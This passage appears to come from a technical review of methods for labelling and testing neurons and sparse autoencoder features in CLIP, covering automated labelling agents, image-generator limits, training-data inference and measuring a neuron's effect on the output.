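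MAIA sometimes stopped too early. After one generated underwater scene activated a neuron more than any ImageNet image had, the agent gave a label specific to that scene without testing other scenes. This may be partly because it is instructed to revise its hypotheses only when activations exceed those in earlier experiments. For CLIP's Africa neuron, this rule would steer the agent away from pictures of people.

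### Steering an image generator towards a neuron

MAIA chooses prompts by reasoning about earlier results. Other methods use the gradient of the neuron's activation, as feature visualisation does, but apply it to the inputs of an image generator. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical code for a text prompt. If G(z, c) is the image that results from noise z and prompt code c, their method looks for

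> the z and c that maximise f(G(z, c))

The method adjusts the code directly, so the image can show something that would be hard to describe in a prompt. But the search needs a good starting point, which the method gets by listing the objects in the neuron's top-activating training images. For CLIP, those images would have to come from a stand-in corpus.

Augustin and colleagues visualised neurons in the last layer of two ImageNet classifiers. Four neurons responded to water, but each responded strongly only to its own kind. The researchers also edited real photographs to raise or lower a neuron's activation while changing the main object as little as possible. For a neuron that earlier researchers had marked as irrelevant to the category "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. The earlier human annotations served as a reference, but they recorded whether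 a feature belonged to the object, not a full description of the neuron.

They tested CLIP only as a whole classifier, using a version trained on LAION data. They searched for images on which CLIP and an ImageNet classifier disagreed, and found that CLIP labelled spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same mistake on real images of such scenes from LAION-5B. Checking real images is a useful control for neurons as well, because it shows whether a result depends on a quirk of generated images.

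*DEXTER* adjusts the words of the prompt, so the prompt remains readable. The language model BERT fills in blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the gradient is used to change BERT's input to raise the activation. In a test on 30 ImageNet categories, an average of 75 out of 100 images activated the target category, compared with 65 when the prompt contained only the category name. The reference labels came from SalientImageNet, where people had marked features as essential or incidental to a category. The tests used image classifiers, not CLIP. The prompt can only contain words that are in the vocabularies of both BERT and the generator's text encoder, which may exclude unusual names.

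### Searching for a better label

Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, LINE, needs only a neuron's activations. It ranks ImageNet's 1,000 category names by how strongly their photographs activate the neuron, then keeps the top five and five random names. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new label, SDXL generates five images of it, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on those images. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader label based on the three highest-scoring ones. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

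The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They did not test CLIP, but they did test Meta's DINOv3, whose training images are also undisclosed. LINE's labels for DINOv3 had an average AUC of 0.94 on *CoSy*, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect. Across all the networks, the language model's own proposals beat the ImageNet names for a quarter of the neurons.

LINE has an advantage on these scores because it searches for labels whose SDXL images activate the neuron, and *CoSy* then tests those labels with more SDXL images. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore replaced LINE's generator with FLUX. LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

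They also tested the labels on a dataset of real images, using Google's SigLIP model to estimate how well each label fitted each image and correlating these estimates with the neurons' activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, and 0.032 for DINOv3. Labels with nearly perfect AUCs predicted very little of how activations varied across real images. SigLIP's errors lower the correlation, and most images have nothing to do with any one label, but the result is still a strong reason not to rely on AUC alone.

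In a third check, on neurons from a scene classifier, the researchers edited real images to remove the labelled object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. In other cases the editing model left the object in place or introduced new artefacts, so the researchers could not tell whether the label or the edit was at fault.

Other recent work extends the agents and adds checks. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can write code that reuses results from earlier experiments and can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label sparse autoencoder features and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds, even if the label is still uncertain.

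*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach to computer models of neurons in monkeys' visual areas. It also generates images that should suppress a neuron, which would suit cases like the negative activations of CLIP's Trump neuron. It ranks the responses to generated images against responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images to show whether the generated images reach the extremes of the neuron's range. But it tries rotations and other transformations of each generated image and keeps the version with the best response, which improves the ranking unless the ImageNet images are treated the same way.

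### When the generator can't draw the concept

If generated images fail to activate a neuron, the label may be wrong or the generator may have drawn the wrong thing. Suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong before the test, and the neuron responds only if the label is right and the generator can draw the concept. If q is the chance that it can, then

> P(label is right | no response) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

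For an ordinary spider, q might be 0.98, so a failed test would leave only a 2 per cent chance that the label is right. For a little-known television drama, q might be 0.1, and the chance would still be 47 per cent. Generating 50 images instead of five wouldn't help, because a generator that can't depict the programme will get all of them wrong.

Image generators also learn from web collections that have gaps. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION images, which CLIP had helped to select, and it uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret prompts. When the neuron being tested also belongs to CLIP, closely related models influence both the test images and the neuron's response. If the text encoder associates a country mainly with its flag, the generator may draw a flag for every prompt about that country. The country's name will then seem to be the right label for a neuron that detects only the flag.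 The error comes from the images, which show less than the label describes, and a person who looks at them can notice this.

Researchers have tried several ways to check the generator:

- **Compare with real images.** *CoSy* compared generated and real images of 50 ImageNet categories and found them fairly similar. It measured similarity with CLIP, so a study of CLIP's neurons should use people or an unrelated model.
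- **Change the generator.** Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's difference for CLIP to 2.44. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that the quality of its tools may be holding the agent back.
- **Start with a misleading prompt.** *DEXTER* started the search for "tiger" with the word "lion", and the search still recovered features of the right category.
- **Add the suspected cause.** *DEXTER* also added the main visual cue from each written explanation to the image prompt, and the target's activation rose.

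*CoSy* also suggests checking the generator's training data for the concept. This is easier for a generator trained on LAION than for CLIP, because researchers can search LAION's captions. For written words, it is safest to render the text in an ordinary font, as OpenAI did, because older generators often misspell words. For a celebrity or a logo, a few real photographs may be a better test than many generated images of doubtful accuracy.

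### Facets that nobody proposed

A successful test shows only that a label predicts activation for the tested images, so the label may still miss other things the neuron responds to. In MAIA's evaluation, every prompt came from one of the competing descriptions. If all the descriptions of the Spider-Man neuron had mentioned only the animal, the test might never have included Spider-Man, and "spider" would have scored very well.

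Language models can suggest some missing facets from general knowledge. A model can easily get from "spider" to "Spider-Man", but it is less likely to suggest velociraptors when testing a neuron for actors, although OpenAI found a neuron that responds to both. LINE missed a feature for graduation attire because none of the ImageNet names it started with were related to that concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that LINE may follow only one facet of a polysemantic neuron. Starting several searches from different web images, written words and feature visualisations would make this less likely.

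Researchers could use artificial neurons to measure how often an agent misses a facet. MAIA's set included neurons for two unrelated concepts, such as trains and musical instruments, but the agent could look for both in top-activating images from a large captioned collection. A harder test would use a neuron that responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider", and remove every example of Spider-Man and the written word from that collection. Repeating this with many neurons would show how often the agent discovers facets missing from its starting images, as outsiders have to do with CLIP.

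## What can be concluded about what a neuron represents?

Calling a unit in CLIP "the Trump neuron" can imply three claims: that it responds to pictures of Donald Trump among the images tested, that CLIP learned to recognise him from its training data, and that CLIP uses this neuron when it matches a picture of him with a caption. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false, and each needs its own evidence.

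| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response: the neuron responds to X | Activations for images of X and for similar images without X | Something that accompanies X causes the response |
| Origin: the model learned X from its training data | The training data, or models trained with and without images of X | The model learned something else that resembles X |
| Use: the model uses the neuron for X | The effect on the output when someone changes the neuron | Other neurons do the work |

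### When a response is enough

A trained network is a fixed function, so its response to an image doesn't depend on where the image came from. If a CLIP neuron activates strongly for a person in a Spider-Man costume and barely at all for the same person in another costume, that is true whatever WIT contains. For some purposes, WIT images may even be the wrong probes. A hospital that uses CLIP to sort scans needs to know how the neurons respond to scans, and a random sample of web images would be little help.

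Researchers who want to measure responses can also use very simple images. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), they made 500 synthetic pictures of shapes, ranked them by how strongly they activated each MLP neuron in CLIP's image encoder, and called the neurons with the lowest entropy highly selective. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over several options:

> entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

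Here p is the share of each option. The entropy for colour would be 0 if all the pictures that activated a neuron showed red shapes, and 1 if half showed red shapes and half showed blue ones.

Such simple pictures leave fewer alternative explanations for a response than photographs do. But they show only how selective the neuron is among those 500 pictures. A neuron that responds most to the red shapes might respond far more to fire engines, or to the word "sale". It would be safe to say that the neuron responds to red shapes more than to other shapes, but saying that it represents red would go well beyond the evidence.

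### When it is not enough

The case for requiring the training distribution rests on the view that a neuron represents what training shaped it to detect. Training changed CLIP's weights only through the images and captions in WIT, so a neuron's response to a very different kind of image may be a by-product. Similarly, a smoke alarm also goes off in shower steam. Someone who tested it only in bathrooms would correctly report that it responds to steam, but most people would still call it a smoke detector because its makers built it to detect smoke.

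The argument for causal evidence is that some uses of a label depend on how the neuron affects the output. Someone who wants to stop CLIP from making a biased association needs to know which neurons produce it, and a strong response doesn't guarantee any effect on the output. Gandelsman and colleagues measured how neurons in a CLIP vision transformer affect the output through later attention layers, and found a significant effect only for neurons in the late MLP layers. An early neuron could therefore have an accurate label but almost no effect through attention layers, although it might still affect the output through later MLP layers, which this measure leaves out.

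Both arguments limit which questions about a neuron the response claim can answer, but neither refutes it. A neuron's response to a clearly described set of images is enough to support a label used only to predict activations. Claims about WIT or CLIP's decisions need more evidence than that.

### From neurons back to the training data

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models, and Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every one. They think that who gets a neuron depends partly on chance, but also seems to depend on how common the person is in the data and how strongly people react to them. CLIP's training dataset, WIT, dates from 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton.

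This explanation is plausible, but all four models were trained on WIT, so they show that a Trump neuron forms reliably on that corpus, not what would happen with another one. A better test would apply MetaCLIP's selection method to web pages archived in 2016 and in 2019, train several models on each collection, and count the neurons for each politician.

The country neurons show why the inference is risky. Every model had an Australia neuron, but only some had a UK neuron. Goh and colleagues concluded that prevalence in the data doesn't fully explain which neurons form. Their point is stronger because the models were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from something else, such as their size, design or random starting values. The researchers suggest that the UK is easy to fold into a Europe neuron, while Australia is both a country and a continent and has no obvious larger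 group.

Bayes' rule shows how much a single neuron can reveal about the corpus:

> odds that X is common, after seeing the neuron = odds before × P(neuron | X common) / P(neuron | X rare)

Suppose a country that is common in the training data gets its own neuron in half of all models, and a rare country gets one in a tenth. Finding a neuron then multiplies the odds that the country is common by 5. Not finding one is weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. These frequencies are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure the real ones for WIT.

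The absence of a dedicated neuron is especially weak evidence because CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons. About 4 per cent of RN50x4's regional neurons represent Africa, which has about 15 per cent of the world's population. We can't conclude from this that 4 per cent of WIT's regional images show Africa, or that CLIP can't distinguish African countries. Goh and colleagues warn against the second conclusion.

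A region's neuron can also stay inactive when a more specific one fires. The names of American cities activate neurons such as the one for the West Coast, but usually not the general United States neuron, even though the Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities. Someone who tested the United States neuron only with city names could conclude that it had little to do with the country.

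### A response without a known origin

Some neurons connect groups of people with crime or violence. One responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". It also responds to the Middle East on a world map. An immigration neuron responds to Latin America.

Goh and colleagues checked that the association with Islam was not limited to one neuron. They compared pictures of words by their activations across the layer, after subtracting the average activations for 10,000 English words to remove what the pictures had in common. The cosine similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, higher than between "Terrorist" and any other word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both were black text on white.

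The response to written words is therefore well established, but its origin is uncertain. CLIP could have learned this association from hostile posts about Muslims, or from news reports about attacks by Islamist groups or attacks on mosques. It might also have put two subjects into one neuron for reasons unrelated to how often they appeared together, as may have happened with the actor and velociraptor neuron. Tests of the trained neuron can't distinguish these explanations.

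Counting captions in a public collection would show how often people on the web mention the two subjects together, but not how often WIT's captions do. Researchers could also train models on a public collection with and without the captions that mention both. If a similar neuron formed only when those captions were included, they would be a likely cause of it in those models. That would make the same explanation more plausible for CLIP, but would not prove it. The neuron deserves attention even if its origin remains uncertain, because a harmful association can affect CLIP's users whatever caused it.

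### Models with known training data

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on data they controlled. They started with a collection of mostly photographs and added images in up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They tested each model on sketches of object categories they had set aside. Guessing among the hundreds of possible categories would have been correct well under 1 per cent of the time.

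| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the test categories |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no added sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of other categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs, the four other styles and sketches of other categories | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test categories | 44.3% |

The second row makes it much harder to infer what was in the training data. These models recognised many sketches even though the researchers had added none to their training images. If a CLIP neuron responds to a sketch of a spider, WIT may have contained such sketches, or CLIP may have combined what it learned from spider photographs and other kinds of drawing. The last row shows that having the right images still helped a lot.

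Doodles gave a different result. A model trained on doodles of some categories correctly classified 50.7 per cent of new doodles from those categories, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles from categories whose doodles it had never seen. Kempf and colleagues estimated which neurons contributed most to each prediction and found that doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with one another. A "dog" label based on photographs may therefore be of little use in explaining how a model recognises a doodle of a dog.

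The experiments used training sets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than WIT's 400 million, and the first collection may have contained a few stray drawings. The results are also more about the models' accuracy than the labels of individual neurons. But they do disprove the rule that a model can recognise only the kinds of picture it trained on.

A much larger comparison used models that other people had already trained. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether each model placed one group of images or words closer to pleasant things than another group. For an image or word w, let

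> s(w) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

The size of the bias is then

> d = (average s for group 1 − average s for group 2) / standard deviation of s across both groups

If flowers averaged 0.06 and insects −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05, d would be 1.6. The researchers ran 26 such tests, including some for race, gender and age, and used a regression to find out what predicted d.

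The training dataset's family was a significant predictor, but the model's design, size and number of training examples were not. Compared with models trained on Conceptual Captions 12M, d was higher by 0.351 for WIT, 0.333 for LAION and 0.314 for MetaCLIP. The largest increase, 0.608, was for a family of datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality.

This is good evidence that training data affects CLIP's associations in general, but it doesn't link any particular association to particular images. The developers who chose a dataset also chose training settings that the regression didn't include, so some of the effect attributed to the dataset may come from those settings. The similar figures for WIT, LAION and MetaCLIP also don't prove that these collections are interchangeable for explaining neurons, because Ghate and colleagues measured the models' final outputs, and two models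 can show the same average bias with very different neurons.

### Reading features with images from the training corpus

*Sparse CLIP* trained its model on 2.2 billion MetaCLIP pairs, so it could interpret the model's features using 80,000 random images from the same collection. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's CLIP because its training data is undisclosed. To get features that were active for only a few inputs, *Sparse CLIP* set negative outputs to zero and expanded the output from 768 numbers to 55,296.

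Drawing probe images from the training collection removes the mismatch between probe and training images, though the sample can still miss rare subjects. The labels also describe a model designed to be interpretable, and the researchers caution that their findings don't directly transfer to existing CLIP models.

They also had copies of the model from different stages of training, so they could see how its features changed while the collection stayed the same. One feature first responded to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another changed from footballers in general to Lionel Messi, and a third from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. What a feature represents therefore depends on how long the model has trained as well as on the data. Even with complete access to WIT, outsiders could not determine from the data alone what each neuron in CLIP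 detects.

A neuron might also respond to one particular photograph because the model memorised it. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that work on measuring memorisation in CLIP is limited. It describes one existing measure, which compares the objects in a possibly memorised image with those in the most similar images from a public dataset. The measure uses CLIP to find those similar images, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of a single neuron.

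A direct test for one neuron would compare two averages:

> memorisation = activation for the image in models trained with it − activation for it in models trained without it

Neuron 89 in one model may have nothing to do with neuron 89 in another, so researchers would have to match neurons by their responses to other images before comparing them. They could do this for models trained on a public collection, but not for CLIP, because they can't retrain it on WIT with one image removed. A substitute dataset may also lack the images that matter most. Ordinary classifiers tend to memorise mislabelled, difficult and unusual examples, and an unusual image in WIT may have no close match elsewhere.

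### Sparse autoencoders depend on images twice

Many researchers now study features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE takes the list of activations x that an image produces in one layer and rebuilds it from a small number of learned directions:

> x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and z is that feature's activation. For a sign with the word "spider" on it, the SAE might use 3 times a direction for spiders plus 2 times a direction for signs, with nearly all other features at zero. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

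> average of [ (size of the error in x)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations) ]

where a larger λ encourages the SAE to use fewer features. CLIP itself doesn't change.

The choice of images matters both when researchers train the SAE and when they label its features. If the SAE leaves out a feature that is active in a share p of the training images, with typical strength a, the average squared error rises by roughly p × a². At equal strength, omitting a feature that appears in one image in 100 adds 1,000 times as much error as omitting one that appears in one image in 100,000. Training to reduce this error therefore strongly favors learning common features first.

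Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Some features were active in about 6 per cent of the examples and others in about 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The artificial data did not reproduce the way real features often occur together, so the exact percentages may not apply to CLIP.

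This is a concern because researchers often train SAEs for CLIP on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) used ImageNet's training images to train SAEs with 30,000 features each on several sizes of CLIP. The researchers found some unexpected features, such as ones for clip art and game graphics, so an SAE trained on ImageNet can learn features outside ImageNet's categories. But a subject that is rare in ImageNet, such as a comic-book character, is less likely to get its own feature, however well CLIP recognises it. Using web images to label the features after training would not add a missing one.

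The choice of probe images affects both which features appear to be active and how coherent they look. *Sparse CLIP* tested Prisma, an existing SAE trained on ImageNet. About 45 per cent of its features were active on 1.2 million ImageNet images, compared with 55 per cent on a smaller set of 800,000 MetaCLIP images. At least a tenth of its features would therefore have seemed dead to someone who used only the ImageNet images.

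They also calculated a clarity score, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. OpenAI's CLIP measured the similarity.

| | ImageNet | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the image set | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| Prisma's SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Daujotas's SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The two SAEs look almost equally good on ImageNet, but Prisma's is clearly better on MetaCLIP. The choice of probe images could therefore affect which SAE a researcher uses, before they label any features.

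Even a feature with consistent top images can have a misleading label. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a "dog" feature may respond to a whole dog or only to its fur. Their test crops the same image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. A feature that stays active on the same patches probably responds to something local, such as fur, while one whose activity moves around depends more on the rest of the picture.

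The researchers average this movement over the five images that activate the feature most, so the result depends on the probe set. Five photographs of long-haired dogs on sofas might give a different result from five cartoons of dogs. The test is still useful because it can reveal a difference that a one-word label leaves out.

### Coherent images from random features

An SAE may not have learned to detect something just because a feature's top images all show it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on CLIP's ViT-B/32 by comparing trained SAEs from four layers with SAEs of the same design with random weights. They chose features that were active less than 0.1 per cent of the time and looked at ImageNet images from several levels of each feature's activation.

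Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The difference between trained and random features was not always sharp. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no scores, so the experiment can't show how often random features look meaningful. The experiment is a reason to include random features in future studies, but it is weak evidence about CLIP's SAEs as a whole.

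Their language-model experiments were more thorough. For Google's Gemma 2, another model wrote a description of each feature from its top examples, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. With fully trained SAEs, the average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers also tested SAEs in which the part that determines which texts activate a feature had fixed random values. About 30 per cent of the features in these SAEs still scored above 0.7.

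Another version scored 0.88, almost as high as the trained SAE. It kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point but let the rest of the SAE learn. Training could still change which texts activated each feature, so the version with fixed random activation patterns is the better comparison for anyone who relies on top images. That version did much worse than the trained SAE.

Random features can look coherent because CLIP has already learned to give similar pictures similar activations, so the pictures furthest along a random direction may well resemble one another. That resemblance would show something CLIP learned, but not that the SAE found a special feature. The BERT study had the same problem, while in AlexNet random mixtures of neurons did much worse than the neurons themselves. The answer may differ between networks and layers, so a study of CLIP needs its own control,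 in which researchers label random directions with the same method and images, and judges rate these and the SAE features without knowing which are which.

### What a neuron does to the output

A neuron's effect on the output can reveal things that its response doesn't. Goh and colleagues studied how CLIP connects pictures with sentences such as "I feel bored". If x is the list of neuron activations for an image and t is the text encoder's output for a sentence, the match between them is approximately

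> x · W t

before scaling, where W is a grid of fixed weights. The list W t then shows how much each neuron raises or lowers the match with that sentence. For "bored", the main contributors were neurons for relaxation and grumpiness. For "pressured", they included a neuron for Asian culture, and for "accepted", an LGBT neuron.

This is the best argument for studying how CLIP uses a neuron. A neuron that responds to Asian culture sounds harmless, and no set of top-activating images would show that it makes CLIP more likely to match a picture with "I feel pressured". To test their approximation, the researchers took the neuron with the largest contribution to each emotion they showed, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. This shows that the neuron can affect the match, but not how much it contributes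 in ordinary photographs, and the test covered only the top neuron for each emotion.

Another experiment in the same study gives weaker evidence that CLIP itself uses the neurons. The researchers trained a simple classifier that relied on an average of three CLIP neurons for each ImageNet category. The right category was among its top five choices 56.4 per cent of the time. The neurons therefore contain useful information about the categories, but the researchers chose the weights using ImageNet's labels, so CLIP might not use the same neurons when it matches a picture with a caption.

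Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, followed neurons in the last layer of OpenAI's ResNet models all the way to the output. Between that layer and the output is a set of attention heads, which decide how much weight to give each position in the picture. The image's final representation is the sum

> Σₙ Σₕ Σᵢ a(h, i) × z(n, i) × w(n, h)

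over all neurons n, heads h and positions i.

- **z(n, i)** is the neuron's activation at a position, including a learned adjustment for that position.
- **a(h, i)** is the weight that the head gives to the position.
- **w(n, h)** is a fixed list of numbers that depends on the neuron and the head.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions. A head that weights these positions by 0.5 and 0.2 adds 2.2 times its list to the output. Another head, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, adds 1.3 times a different list. The main model Bu and Gandelsman studied has 48 heads, so one neuron can change the output in 48 directions, and a single label may not describe all of them.

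They tested this by simplifying the contributions and measuring how well the model still classified ImageNet pictures. Accuracy stayed at its normal 70.7 per cent with one direction for each pair of neuron and head, but fell to 66.9 per cent with one direction for each whole neuron. With four directions per neuron, it recovered to 70.0 per cent.

They also replaced the contributions of the least important 80 per cent of pairs with their averages, and accuracy fell by only about 5 per cent. Replacing a contribution with its average removes its information about a particular picture without setting it to an unusual value such as zero.

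Some neuron-head pairs were more specific than the neuron itself. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, but its contribution through head 21 was largest for pictures of butterfly patterns on clothing. Other pairs still mixed unrelated subjects, and Bu and Gandelsman's method works only for the last layer.

This kind of evidence can also mislead when several neurons have the same function. If the Spider-Man neuron had a close duplicate, replacing its activation with the average might barely change the output, even though CLIP normally uses it. The effect also has to be specific. Replacing the activation should weaken the match between pictures of Spider-Man and the caption "Spider-Man" much more than it weakens the match between pictures of other superheroes and suitable captions. Otherwise the neuron may contribute something general, such as bright colours.

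### The images that this method still needs

According to the formula, a pair's contribution always points along w(n, h), which comes from the model's published weights. An outsider could in principle compute this direction and compare it with text without using any images. Bu and Gandelsman instead estimated it from the images with the largest contributions, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures for most tests and 5,000 to describe whole neurons.

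Measuring how often and how strongly a pair matters requires images. The researchers used the same 1,000 pictures to rank the pairs and calculate the averages. If a subject appears in one picture in 5,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 shows it. A pair for a comic-book character could therefore rank among the least important 80 per cent simply because ImageNet has few comics. Gandelsman and colleagues also used ImageNet to find that each neuron matters for fewer than 2 per cent of images. For a neuron that detects something rare in ImageNet, the figure might be much higher on web images.

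The text descriptions also left out some of what the images showed. The words that best described neuron 624's contribution through head 21 included "butterfly" but nothing about clothing, so the researchers noticed the clothing only by looking at images. For another neuron, whose top images showed people, the closest words were "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated". To study a celebrity or brand neuron this way, an outsider would need a word list with the right names and a large sample of web images, and would have to rerank the neuron-head pairs on that sample.
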